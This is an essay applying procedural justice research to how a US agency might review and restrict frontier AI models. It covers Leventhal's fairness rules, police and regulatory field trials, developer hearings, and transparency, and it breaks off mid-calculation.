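The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker founded the field with *Procedural Justice* (1975), which describes their experiments on how people like to settle disputes. They distinguished control over a decision from control over the process, meaning the chance to present one's own evidence and arguments, which psychologists now call *voice*. Participants were willing to let a third party decide as long as they could put their own case, and they rated such a procedure fairer whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted voice out of self-interest, because presenting evidence makes a good result more likely.

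Allan Lind and Tyler offered a different explanation, the relational account, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the group it represents, so an official who listens to them shows that they count. If so, people should value a chance to speak even when it cannot change the result. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by letting some students give their views only after the experimenter had announced the decision. Those students rated the procedure fairer than did students who never got to speak, though less fair than did students who spoke beforehand.

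In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, Tyler argues that deterrence is costly and does little to make people comply, so authorities should rely on people's sense that they ought to obey. CPHLR's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), an overview for public health lawyers, applies this argument to rules such as wearing masks, where a government cannot watch everyone and so coercion fails. The Commerce Department is in a similar position with AI developers, because it cannot see most of what happens inside them.

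In Tyler's theory, people notice when officials act fairly, those who think the treatment was fair come to see the authority as legitimate, and those who see it as legitimate comply. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) say this research gives legal authorities "a clear road map" for creating public trust. An agency controls only its own conduct, so it benefits only if each of these steps follows.

### Leventhal's rules applied to a finding

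The most useful version of the theory for someone drafting a procedure is the list of six rules that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal published in 1980. He thought voice was too narrow a test and proposed these as the rules people use to judge a procedure.

| Leventhal's rule | What it requires | A design choice for an AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone, and over time | Write the standard and the timetable before the first case, and use them for every developer whose model crosses the same threshold |
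| Bias suppression | Decision makers keep self-interest and fixed opinions out | Officials who negotiate with the developer on other business, or who have attacked it in public, do not sign the finding |
| Accuracy | Good information and informed opinion | Testers reproduce a reported bypass, and try it on models already on sale, before anyone acts on it |
| Correctability | A way to change or reverse a bad decision | Someone other than the signer must answer a request for reconsideration by a fixed date |
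| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | The agency takes comments from business users, security researchers and allied governments as well as the developer |
| Ethicality | Decent conduct, without deception or abuse of private information | Officials use confidential test results only for the finding and do not trade a clearance for unrelated favors |

On the published evidence, the government did worst on accuracy in June 2026. Before the letter went out, government testers could have run the comparison with weaker models that Anthropic made later. If the weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, officials would have known that withdrawing Fable 5 would remove little danger. If they hadn't, officials would have had a reason to publish.

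If officials think a model is too dangerous to leave on sale until a hearing, they can issue a provisional order, as regulators in other fields usually do. The order would expire after, say, ten days unless the agency had by then given the developer the evidence in writing, heard its answer and confirmed the finding. The experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley suggests that people see a procedure as somewhat fairer if they are heard, even after the decision. Lutnick's letter of June 12 was in force "until further notice", so officials had no deadline for finishing the work.

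The rules can conflict. A model that writes exploits and a model that gives advice on pathogens need different tests, which seems to go against consistency, but the agency can apply the same steps and standard of proof to both. Representativeness is harder to reconcile with bias suppression, because the people who know most about a model are often its developer's customers, rivals or investors. Amazon, which reported the bypass, was an investor in Anthropic at the time. The agency can still use such reports if it requires everyone who submits evidence to disclose their financial interests.

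Tyler and his followers add respect, which Leventhal covers only loosely. During the June dispute, officials disparaged a developer anonymously to reporters. An agency can forbid its staff to do this without reducing safety.

### Police stops in Queensland and Scotland

Lorraine Mazerolle's group ran the first randomized field trial of the theory at drink-driving roadblocks around Brisbane, Australia, between December 2009 and June 2010. Officers normally gave drivers instructions for a breath test that took less than 20 seconds. At 30 of the 60 roadblocks, chosen at random, officers instead followed a card covering four principles. They told drivers that the stop was random, to show neutrality. They also explained why drink-driving worried them, asked for drivers' views on policing, and thanked them at the end.

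Mazerolle, Bennett, Antrobus and colleagues (2012) reported in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* that drivers who got the longer script were more satisfied with the police (*d* = 0.18) and more compliant during the stop (*d* = 0.07). Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, the average driver who got the longer script scored higher than about 57% of the other group on satisfaction and about 53% on compliance. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

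These small gains come from a survey sent to 21,000 drivers, of whom only 13.2% responded, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of program evaluations. The researchers measured compliance by asking drivers whether they had done what the officer told them. In the script group, 17.4% said the stop had changed their view of the police, compared with 12.5% in the other group, but the researchers did not ask whether the change was for the better.

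MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the trial in Scotland over the Christmas period of 2013. They sorted 20 road policing units into ten similar pairs and randomly chose one unit in each pair to use the new approach. Scottish officers had objected to a fixed script, so the researchers gave them a list of key messages and a leaflet to hand out. Drivers stopped before and after the change got a questionnaire, and 816 of 12,431 (6.6%) returned it.

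The results went in the wrong direction. Drivers' ratings of how fairly officers had treated them rose by 0.14 on the researchers' scale in the units that carried on as usual, and fell by 0.04 in the units with the new messages. The difference between these changes is −0.19 (the figures don't match exactly because of rounding), and for satisfaction with the stop it is −0.21. The estimates for general trust in the police and for legitimacy were also negative, but none of them was distinguishable from zero.

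MacQueen and Bradford conclude that something in the intervention had damaged drivers' sense of fair treatment, but their evidence for harm is weaker than this suggests. The two effects are significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. The researchers also randomized only 20 units, and their statistical model allowed for differences between pairs of units but not between the two units in a pair. The trial is better evidence that the Queensland gains were not reproduced than that fairness backfires.

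In Queensland the ordinary stop was abrupt, so a few polite sentences were a real change. But Scottish officers already explained why they had stopped people and tried to put them at ease. At least 80% of the drivers who answered were favorable on every question about the stop except whether the officer had let them express their views, where 73% were. MacQueen and Bradford suggest that the extra messages may have made the stops longer, or that officers anxious to remember everything may have sounded as if they were reading from a card. In slides on the trial, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, they also report problems with police culture and with how fairly officers thought their own organization treated them.

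An agency that sends letters without giving reasons is closer to Queensland's starting point than to Scotland's, so it has room to improve. But the Scottish trial is a warning against adding fairness only as wording, and a press release paragraph about "our commitment to a fair and transparent process" is the equivalent of the leaflet. Developers and journalists will judge the agency by whether its testers can answer their questions.

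Training can at least change how officials behave. Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, ran a randomized trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City and found that fairness training changed how they saw their work and how they acted in the field.

### Correlation and cause

Most of the evidence for Tyler's theory comes from surveys in which people who think an authority is fair also tend to think it legitimate. Walters and Bolger (2019) pooled 64 studies, most of them about the police, with about 112,000 participants in total. They found a correlation of 0.47 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, 0.14 between legitimacy and compliance with the law, and 0.10 between perceived fairness and compliance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 22% for fairness and legitimacy but only 1%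 for fairness and compliance.

Walters and Bolger then looked only at the 12 samples from studies that followed people over time, which are better at showing what comes first. A rise of one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.32 standard deviations in legitimacy, and a one-standard-deviation rise in legitimacy went with a rise of 0.22 in compliance. The direct path from fairness to compliance was −0.007, effectively zero. Multiplying the two links gives an effect through legitimacy of about 0.07 standard deviations. These studies therefore fit Tyler's chain from fairness through legitimacy to compliance, but the effect on compliance is very small.

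Even the first link may not be causal. Among the 816 Scottish drivers in Walters and Bolger's data, perceived fairness and legitimacy correlated at 0.64, well above the average. Yet when officers in the same trial tried to act more fairly, neither measure rose. Drivers' existing opinions of the police probably affect how fair they think a stop is, and that alone would produce a strong correlation.

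Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, see little evidence across the field that policies to make officers treat people more fairly change views of police legitimacy and, through them, compliance. They think people's opinions of the police come from a lifetime of family, community and historical influences, which one encounter will hardly shift. Tyler, replying to an earlier version in 2017, took their complaint to be that no randomized experiment had shown that fair policing cuts crime. Nagin and Telep answer that their objection is about where opinions come from and does not depend on the lack of a trial. They accept that training changes officers' attitudes and that fair treatment is worth having for its own sake. Thacher, in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, likewise finds convincing evidence that fairness is associated with cooperation, but little evidence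 that deliberate efforts to be fair increase it.

Newer trials leave the dispute open. Weisburd and colleagues (2022) trained officers who patrolled high-crime spots in several American cities and compared them with officers without the training in similar spots. The trained officers behaved more fairly and made many fewer arrests, and recorded crime in their areas fell by 14% relative to the comparison areas. Residents were less likely to see the police as harassing people or using unnecessary force, but they did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate. The drop in crime fits Tyler's theory, but the residents' answers don't support his explanation that people obey because they have come to see the police as legitimate.

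Nagin and Telep's doubts are strongest about theft and violence, which nearly everyone thinks are wrong whatever the police do. Few people have a moral conviction about how soon a company should report a bypass to CAISI, so people who comply with such a rule do so partly because of who made it and how. The theory may therefore apply more to technical regulation than to street crime.

### Whether people like the decision

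The largest test of Tyler's claim about acceptance comes from Sweden. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 described experiments that changed the procedure itself, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. The group then ran 27 experiments of its own.

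In 18 of the experiments, participants read a short description of a decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, made by experts at the local school agency or by citizens in a referendum. The other nine took place in high school classes. The researchers gave each class about $290, which the students could keep for a party or donate to Doctors Without Borders, and varied how the class reached its decision. In every experiment, the researchers asked participants beforehand what result they wanted, and afterward how fair the procedure had been and how willing they were to accept the decision.

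This design makes it possible to follow an effect step by step. In the first experiment, 312 adults, whom the researchers had recruited at Gothenburg's main railway station, read about the ban on religious symbols. All measures run from 0 to 1. A referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 compared with a decision by experts. Moving from the lowest to the highest rating of fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. Allowing for a small direct effect of −0.011, the gain in acceptance from a better procedure was

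0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 ≈ 0.097.

Getting the result they wanted raised people's acceptance directly by 0.323. It also raised their rating of the procedure by 0.196, which fed into acceptance in turn, so the total was

0.323 + 0.196 × 0.378 ≈ 0.397.

The result mattered about four times as much as the procedure. A referendum is also a far bigger concession than most agencies could make.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the procedure on perceived fairness | Effect of the procedure on acceptance | Effect of a favored outcome on acceptance |
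|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts | 312 adults | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Experts decide after a discussion, instead of without one | 118 students | 0.17 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.18 |
| Neutral organizer instead of one who forces a second vote to help the losing side | 210 students | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Referendum instead of local council, on a ban on begging | 1,001 adults, national sample | 0.12 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.42 |

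Across the 27 experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, the median effect on acceptance was 0.34 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure, a much larger gap than the roughly twofold difference they describe. The outcome had a significant effect in all 27 and the procedure in only seven. In 25 of the experiments, people who got what they wanted also thought the procedure fairer. A developer that has lost a product will therefore find fault even with a good procedure, so its complaints alone aren't enough to conclude that the procedure was bad.

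Two of these experiments resemble what an AI agency might do. Letting students discuss the question before an expert decided made the procedure seem fairer but hardly raised acceptance, although a study of 118 students could have missed a modest effect. Removing an obvious bias raised acceptance by 0.14, the second-largest effect of any procedure the researchers tried. An agency with limited time should probably deal with obvious bias before it adds consultations.

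Most participants in the Swedish studies were high school students, though the national sample of adults produced the same result. The researchers mostly compared respectable arrangements with each other, and they draw their conclusion for a "decent democratic authority" that wants to improve on what it already does. The government that gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice by telephone was not in that position. The researchers also measured acceptance of single decisions, and they allow that fair arrangements may build trust in an authority over many years. An agency that expects to issue findings on dozens of models has reason to want that trust, even if no single finding becomes more popular.

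Policy losers are hard to win over by other means too. In a separate survey experiment and case study, Esaiasson and co-authors found that politicians gained more by listening to citizens and explaining themselves than by following majority opinion. But this worked only if citizens believed the politicians had paid attention, and those who disliked the decision seldom believed it. Linda Skitka, a psychologist, has argued that fairness matters little to people with a strong moral conviction about the outcome, though Tyler disputes this.

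Robert MacCoun, a co-author of Tyler's, warned in 2005 that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation. Officials could respond to the finding about late voice by making their decision first and hearing companies afterwards. Thacher therefore argues that tactics for winning compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. The small effects in Sweden give officials less reason to hold a sham hearing, since it would win little acceptance from the people who lost.

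### People who only watch

An AI safety finding is like a building permit ruling for the developer, who deals directly with officials, but more like a ban or a tax for members of the public, who have no contact with them. Most research on procedural fairness concerns direct contact, so the police trials are more useful to an agency for dealing with Anthropic than for convincing the public. Even then, companies may respond differently from the drivers in those trials. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) noted that the tradition mostly concerns encounters between individuals, but also that field researchers kept meeting managers whose sense of unfair treatment had weakened their companies' commitment to the rules. Later field experiments on firms test this effect more directly.

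The public will usually learn about the procedure from a line or two in a news story, much as the Swedish participants learned who had decided on the ban. A feature that no journalist can describe in a sentence will probably have no effect on most people. A journalist can write that "the secretary could not overrule the testers" but can't describe an eleven-step consultation process that briefly.

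Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist ran survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States on environmental risk, a subject closer to AI safety. They varied whether experts let the public have a say. According to Esaiasson and colleagues, this made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. AI safety may not yet be that important to many Americans, since more than half told Verasight in June that they did not know enough to choose between Anthropic and the government. People without a preferred outcome have less reason to judge the procedure by its result, so they may give more weight to facts about the procedure. That is a guess based on the Swedish model, and nobody seems to have tested it on an AI finding.

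The Swedish experiments also measured acceptance, but an agency that issues a finding first needs people to believe it. No procedure will discover the right answer to whether religious symbols should be banned, which is a question of values, but whether a filter stops requests for exploit code is a question of fact, and some procedures are much better than others at answering it. An observer therefore has a reason to care about the procedure even if they don't care about being treated well.

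Which rules help depends on why people distrust the government. The accuracy rule helps with people who think the government is incompetent. Better tests do little to persuade people who doubt its motives, so rules against bias matter more for them, provided that outsiders can see that officials follow those rules. Giving the company a courteous hearing reassures neither group unless the company uses it to correct a mistake.

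### People who already doubt the authority

In *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009) used Australian surveys on taxation, social security and policing to test whether fair treatment still works on people who question the law itself and not only the officials who enforce it. Perceived fairness was more closely related to compliance among people who doubted that the laws were legitimate than among people who accepted them. That is encouraging for an agency with a skeptical public. One explanation is that people who accept a law obey it anyway, so good treatment adds little.

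However, these are surveys, and Nagin and Telep's objection fully applies to them. The respondents also reported their own compliance. Walters and Bolger's collection includes a study that followed 359 Australian tax offenders, who had good reason to resent the tax office, over time. Among them, perceived fairness correlated at 0.57 with legitimacy but only 0.11 with compliance.

In *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, Murphy (2016) distinguishes two kinds of defiance. Resistant people object to how an authority uses its power, while dismissive people do not accept its authority over them. She followed tax offenders and people who had recently dealt with the police, and found that fair treatment can promote compliance.

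Both attitudes appeared in the summer of 2026. A security researcher who thought the June 12 order was rushed and badly reasoned was objecting to how the Commerce Department had used its power. Written evidence, a deadline and a neutral signer would address much of that complaint. A lawyer who thought export law was never meant to cover chatbots was objecting to the department's use of that law at all. The department cannot meet that objection with a better hearing under the same law, but Congress could by passing a statute that sets out who may judge a model and by what standard.

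## Hearing the companies affected, and whether they then comply

Until Congress passes such a statute, officials have to deal with developers under existing law. Like the drivers in the police trials, developers meet officials in person, but they also have shareholders, lawyers and competitors. Researchers disagree about what makes companies obey a regulator.

### Why firms obey regulators

The simplest explanation of why firms comply is deterrence. A firm complies when the penalty multiplied by its chance of being caught exceeds the cost of complying. If a safeguard costs $10 million and the firm puts its chance of being caught at 5%, only a penalty above $200 million would persuade it to comply.

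Firms seem to care more about whether violations will be detected than about the size of the penalty. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes and compared their answers with inspection records. Homes complied somewhat better if their heads expected inspectors to notice violations, but how likely or severe they expected punishment to be did not predict compliance.

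Short, Toffel and colleagues (*Sending a Message*, 2026) tested deterrence with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wrote to 20,000 building contractors in California asking them to get a certificate for working safely around lead paint. Some letters only gave information, while others stressed the risk of an inspection, the business a certificate could bring, or the contractor's role in protecting the community. The letter about inspections raised certification most, although the agency did no extra inspections. But an agency can easily check whether a contractor has a certificate. The threat of inspection may do much less to make an AI developer report a weakness that only its own staff have found.

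Tyler's explanation is that managers feel a duty to obey an authority that they think has treated them fairly. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) followed 341 of the nursing homes through two inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart. It asked directors about six aspects of fairness, and only one was associated with better ratings on the government's 31 standards. This was control over the process, meaning the director felt that inspectors had let them speak and had taken notice. The evidence is weak because one result out of six could be luck. The directors also answered after the second inspection, so those whose ratings had improved may have remembered the inspectors more kindly.

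Treating firms unfairly can do damage that doesn't appear in compliance records. An American nursing home lobbyist told the researchers that an owner who resented a fine would pay it by cutting the budget for meat and eggs, and would blame the officials. A resentful AI developer could similarly obey an order to the letter but send its least useful engineers to meet the testers.

A regulator's fairness may matter only to managers who deal with it directly. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues gave business professionals hypothetical scenarios about pollution. Fairness and legitimacy affected their stated intentions only when the scenario involved direct contact with regulators. If this holds for AI, treating Anthropic fairly will have little effect on OpenAI, and officials need to deal with each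 developer directly.

Firms also obey to protect their reputation or to make money. Rorie and colleagues describe research suggesting that some firms exceed the rules to please customers, to earn goodwill in case of a later violation, or to encourage strict rules that their rivals will struggle to meet. Shimshack and Ward found that ordinary economic incentives explain at least some cases of plants polluting less than the law allows. A developer that does more than officials ask may therefore be acting out of self-interest.

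*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1995; first published in 1992) combines these explanations. It recommends that regulators start with persuasion and escalate to sanctions only if persuasion fails. John Braithwaite draws the approach as a pyramid, with the cheap, mild measures that regulators use most at the bottom and the harshest at the top. Regulators should also step back down once a firm cooperates. On his web page *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite writes that firms cooperate at the bottom because they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. In the nursing homes, officials could withhold a funding increase, stop paying for new residents, end funding altogether or take away the home's license.

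On June 12, 2026, the government went from a telephone request to a worldwide license requirement in about four hours. Its defenders can say that it tried persuasion first and failed. But it skipped every step in between, such as a written warning, a joint test of the bypass or a limit on the risky coding functions. If officials believed an attack was imminent, they had reason to skip those steps, but they did not say so in the letter.

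Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, note that researchers had rarely tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole, though there was a good deal of evidence for its parts. The theory also gives officials a lot of discretion, and Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, warns that without guidance or training they may become inconsistent or play favorites. An AI agency that wants to escalate gradually should therefore write down the steps, and what moves a developer up or down, before it has a case.

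### Asking 1,200 Vietnamese firms

The best evidence on hearing companies comes from a randomized experiment in Vietnam, which the political scientist Edmund Malesky and the management scholar Markus Taussig published in 2019 as *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*. In 2014, while the labor ministry was drafting a rule on storing and handling hazardous chemicals, they worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which has close ties to the government, to visit 1,200 firms that used such chemicals.

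The researchers divided the firms at random into three groups. The 388 control firms saw a video about the chamber's work. Another 295 received the draft rule and a video explaining its main clauses. The remaining 517 got the same information, but the researchers also asked for their comments on each clause and later mailed them a report on what the ministry had changed. About 13 months after the first visits, the chamber offered every firm a free inspection by a chemical safety expert, and 830 firms took part in the second round.

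Malesky and Taussig measured opinion by asking firms whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Among firms that had been asked for comments, agreement rose from 49.8% to 73.4%. Among the other firms, it rose from 52.4% to 69.2%, perhaps because all the firms had received unusual attention. The gain was 6.8 percentage points larger among firms asked for comments, but 2.6 points of that came from their lower starting point. The researchers call this measure legitimacy, but the question is mainly about competence, and a manager could agree with it and still think officials take bribes.

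The effect on behavior was larger. Of the 830 firms, 38% talked to the expert but would not let them into the factory. Firms that could comment were about 9 percentage points more likely than the control group to let the expert in. Firms that only received information were no more likely to do so, which suggests that better information did not cause the increase.

The result on compliance is less certain. The experts judged that firms that admitted them met 61% of the relevant clauses on average. They couldn't inspect the rest, so the researchers scored those firms as meeting none. On that basis, firms with a chance to comment complied with 40.9% of the clauses, against 35.4% in the control group, a gain of 5.5 points. But opening more doors would produce almost the same gain even if no factory became safer:

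9.3 points more access × 0.61 compliance ≈ 5.7 points.

Malesky and Taussig tested how much the gain in compliance depends on how they scored firms that refused to let the experts in. The gain stays statistically significant if those firms complied with up to about 32% of the clauses, and it disappears if they complied with about 60%. In districts where nearly every firm let the experts in, the gain was similar, at about 6 points, but with only 207 firms it could be due to chance. The increase in access is therefore the firmer finding, although the researchers' preregistered plan did not list access as a measure of compliance. Access also matters more to an AI agency, which needs developers to let testers see internal test results and incident reports.

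Few of the firms' comments changed the rule, and 72% of the firms that could comment said nothing specific enough to use. The effects of inviting comments did not shrink when the researchers left out the firms with usable comments, so being asked seems to have mattered more than changing the rule.

The effect is probably smaller for frontier developers than for the Vietnamese firms. It was strongest in small firms, which Vietnamese officials seldom consult, whereas Anthropic had daily meetings with officials in June. Companies that build products on a model, such as Legion LegalTech, are more like the Vietnamese firms, so asking for their views might have more effect. Unsafe chemicals endanger the factory owner as well as others, while a hacking tool mostly endangers other people. Malesky and Taussig doubt whether their result extends to rules that protect outsiders.

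### Firms that officials consult and ignore

Malesky and Taussig (2017), in *The Danger of Not Listening to Firms*, found that taking part in drafting a rule made Vietnamese firms more likely to comply only if they saw the government as responsive to their input. Otherwise, they were less likely to comply than firms that had not taken part.

Researchers cannot randomly assign a firm's opinion of the government, and firms that already disliked it may have been more likely both to feel ignored and to break rules. Still, this result usefully qualifies the experiment, in which the ministry rarely followed the firms' comments. Those firms had received a report answering some of the comments, and 91% said that commenting had improved their opinion of the rule. They had also been consulted only once. Malesky and Taussig expect firms to stop believing in consultation if it never changes anything.

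An agency that cannot change its decision should not ask for comments on it. If the only open question is how to phase in a restriction, officials should say so and ask about that.

### Whether the American reviews are voluntary

Officials and critics disagree about whether developers are free to refuse to participate. President Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in his June order, and the White House calls participation voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer and so gave the government a licensing system in practice. Two weeks after the government imposed those controls, OpenAI's Sam Altman described the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as "bad news".

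Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cites a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for the lists of partners that got their cybersecurity models. The White House described this as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources did not accept that description.

No statute or order requires a developer to submit a model, so the critics are wrong in law. In practice, they have the better case, though it rests on very few examples. Anthropic kept its models available after the telephone request and faced export controls the same afternoon. OpenAI agreed to a request and was able to launch its model generally within two weeks. But Fable 5 was already on sale with a reported bypass, so the government may have been reacting to the bypass rather than the refusal. If a developer declined a review, released its model and faced no penalty, that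 would be good evidence for the government.

Officials could make the claim that reviews are voluntary more believable by promising in writing that declining one will not by itself lead to restrictions, and by listing what would. Calling reviews voluntary also affects appeals, because a developer can't appeal a decision that officials deny making. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whichever legal power an administration uses.

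### Why a developer complied

A developer may comply with a finding because it fears the consequences of refusing, agrees with the finding, profits from complying, or thinks it ought to obey. An official can tell these reasons apart because each stops producing compliance under different conditions.

| Reason for complying | When it gives out | What officials would see |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a penalty | Officials can't check, or a court limits their powers | The developer reports only the weaknesses that testers were likely to find |
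| Agreement with the requirement | The developer thinks a requirement is useless | It had the safeguard before anyone asked, and keeps it when the requirement ends |
| Commercial interest | The safeguard loses customers, or rivals don't need it | It advertises the safeguard and lobbies to have rivals bound by the same rule |
| Duty to obey | It thinks officials exceeded their powers or treated it unfairly | It obeys a rule that it has argued against, including parts that nobody can check |

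Anthropic's new classifier presumably annoys paying customers, since it blocks more of their harmless work. That is evidence against a narrow commercial motive, but the company needed its models back on the market, so fear of continued controls explains the classifier just as well. It would be more telling if Anthropic kept the classifier strict after officials stopped watching.

An agency can also measure how candid a developer is. CAISI could record the serious weaknesses it finds on its own, then ask the developer for its dated internal records of the same weaknesses. If the developer had known about 12 of 15 and reported only three, officials would learn more from that than from any statement about cooperation. There are too few frontier developers for a randomized trial on the scale of the Vietnamese one, so officials will depend on records like these.

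### A hearing for developers

The Australian nursing home inspections in the 1990s study are a workable model. Inspectors met the staff to discuss draft ratings and sometimes went back to gather more information. They sent a final report within ten days, and the home then had six weeks to object. For an AI finding, officials could fit a similar hearing into the 30 days of early access in Trump's order:

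1. On the first day, the agency gives the developer written notice of the model version, the risk in question, the standard and the legal power it is relying on.
2. By day 15, it sends the case to answer: its draft conclusion, the test results and enough detail to reproduce any bypass. If some of this is classified, it briefs developer staff who have security clearances.
3. The developer has a week to reply in writing and can ask for a meeting between its engineers and the testers.
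4. By day 30, the agency issues its finding with a written response to each of the developer's main points, saying which it accepted and why it rejected the others.
5. The developer then has six weeks to appeal to an official who neither signed the finding nor works for the person who did. That official must answer by a fixed date.

The timings are suggestions, and in an emergency the agency can issue the provisional order described earlier and hold the hearing while it is in force. The second and fourth steps matter most. With a written case in June, Anthropic could have submitted its comparison with weaker models while officials were still deciding. The response to each point shows a developer whether anyone listened, which the 2017 study suggests is essential.

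The appeal is the weakest step, because Trump's order creates no right that a company can enforce in court. An agency can promise and provide an internal appeal, but only Congress can reliably guarantee review by a judge. After each case, an outside interviewer should ask the developer whether officials took notice of what it said and whether anything it said influenced the result. When Makkai and Braithwaite put these questions to nursing home directors, 71% agreed that officials took notice and 49% agreed that what they said had influenced the result.

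### How a private hearing looks from outside

A hearing that helps a developer trust the agency can make the public distrust it. Someone who suspects favoritism will see officials meet a rich company behind closed doors and then let its product back on the market. An outsider can't tell whether the agency honestly corrected a test error or did the company a political favor.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that in August the White House met staff from top technology companies to go through its unpublished framework for reviewing AI models. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that in October the framework was still unpublished and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Consulting the companies was sensible, since they would have to work with the framework. But the public learned of the meeting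 from unnamed sources and could not see what the companies had asked for or received.

The suspicion has some basis. Malesky and Taussig cite research on American federal rules showing that comments from business are more likely than others to change a rule. Their own experiment can't show how consultation looks to outsiders, because they surveyed the firms and not the workers the chemical rule protects.

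John Braithwaite argues that if regulation involves only the state and business, money will corrupt it, so a third party is needed. At an AI hearing, this could be an observer with a security clearance and no financial tie to any developer, such as a security researcher or consumer advocate. A developer may say less about its weaknesses in front of a critic, so the agency could hold the technical meeting without the observer and let the observer read the full record afterward. The observer would keep the technical details secret but could say publicly whether officials changed their conclusion after the hearing, and whether the record contains evidence to justify the change.

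## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

An agency can have an observer read the record of a hearing on the public's behalf instead of publishing it, but should do this only for material it has to keep secret. To identify that material, it has to review the file part by part.

A government's file on a frontier model holds four kinds of material. The *rules* cover the standard for adequate safeguards, which models must meet it, and the steps and deadlines of a review. The *evidence* is what testers tried and what happened. The *deliberations* are the drafts, legal advice, meetings and internal disagreements. The *decision* is the finding and its limits, such as the model version, users and risk it covers, and what would reopen it.

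Only a small part of a safety file would help an attacker. A working jailbreak is dangerous as soon as someone posts it, but a 30-day deadline gives an attacker nothing to use. In June 2026 the public learned something about the government's decisions from letters that journalists obtained, but almost nothing about the evidence. The White House had not yet written the rules, and when it finished them in August it kept them secret too, although rules are usually the safest part of a file to publish.

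### Seeing inside and being told why

The law professor Cary Coglianese distinguished two kinds of openness in *The Transparency President?* (2009), an article on Barack Obama's promises of open government. *Fishbowl transparency* lets outsiders see what officials are doing, through open meetings, released emails and published data. *Reasoned transparency* means that officials explain why they acted. A government can provide either without the other. It might release ten thousand emails and still leave readers unable to work out why it cleared a model, or it might meet in private and then publish a careful account of how the test results met the standard.

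An agency that tests AI models can't let the public watch much of its work, because its staff spend their meetings discussing weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. It has far less excuse for withholding the reasons for its decisions. But people who read those reasons have to trust officials about the evidence, and cynics will suspect that officials wrote the account to justify a decision they had already made. So the agency also has to release enough of its records for someone to be able to show that the account is false, if it is.

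### Whether openness raises trust

Advocates of open government often promise that it will make people trust officials more. Experiments give them limited support.

De Fine Licht, Naurin, Esaiasson and colleagues (2014), in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, gave people written scenarios in which representatives made decisions in schools, and varied how open the process was. Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure, but carefully justifying a closed-door decision afterward worked just as well as letting people watch. Letting people watch worked better only when the representatives came close to an ideal of reasoned debate.

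Officials arguing about a jailbreak at short notice will seldom come close to that ideal, so an agency would probably gain little by publishing transcripts of its meetings. A good explanation can provide most of the benefit with much less risk to security. However, the scenarios concerned schools, where few people expect corruption, and a public that already suspects favoritism may want more than an explanation.

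The subject of the decision also matters. In another experiment, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht found that openness helped decision makers less in areas where they have to weigh money against people's lives or health, a trade-off that many people find offensive in itself. Findings on AI safeguards involve trade-offs of this kind. An official who clears a model because its filter stops a technique 99% of the time has accepted that it will fail the other 1%. If the agency publishes that reasoning, some readers will think worse of the agency for it.

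People in different countries also react differently to openness. For *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu, Hong and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and a similar series of three in South Korea. Openness had a weak effect on trust in both countries and sometimes lowered it, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The researchers attribute the difference to national culture, including how people regard authority. The experiments can't establish that, because the two countries differ in too many ways, but an American agency should not assume that a report that reassures the Dutch will also reassure South Koreans. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2022), which pooled the research, found that transparency is associated with slightly higher trust on average.

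Small average effects are what one should expect if people take in what they read. Return to the observer who thinks a model has a 70% chance of being safe, and suppose that this observer fully trusts the testers, who again pass every safe model and 10% of unsafe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 700 safe and 30 unsafe ones pass, so a published pass raises the observer's belief that the model is safe to 700 ÷ 730, or about 96%. The other 270 models fail, and a published failure lowers the belief to zero. The average belief after publication is

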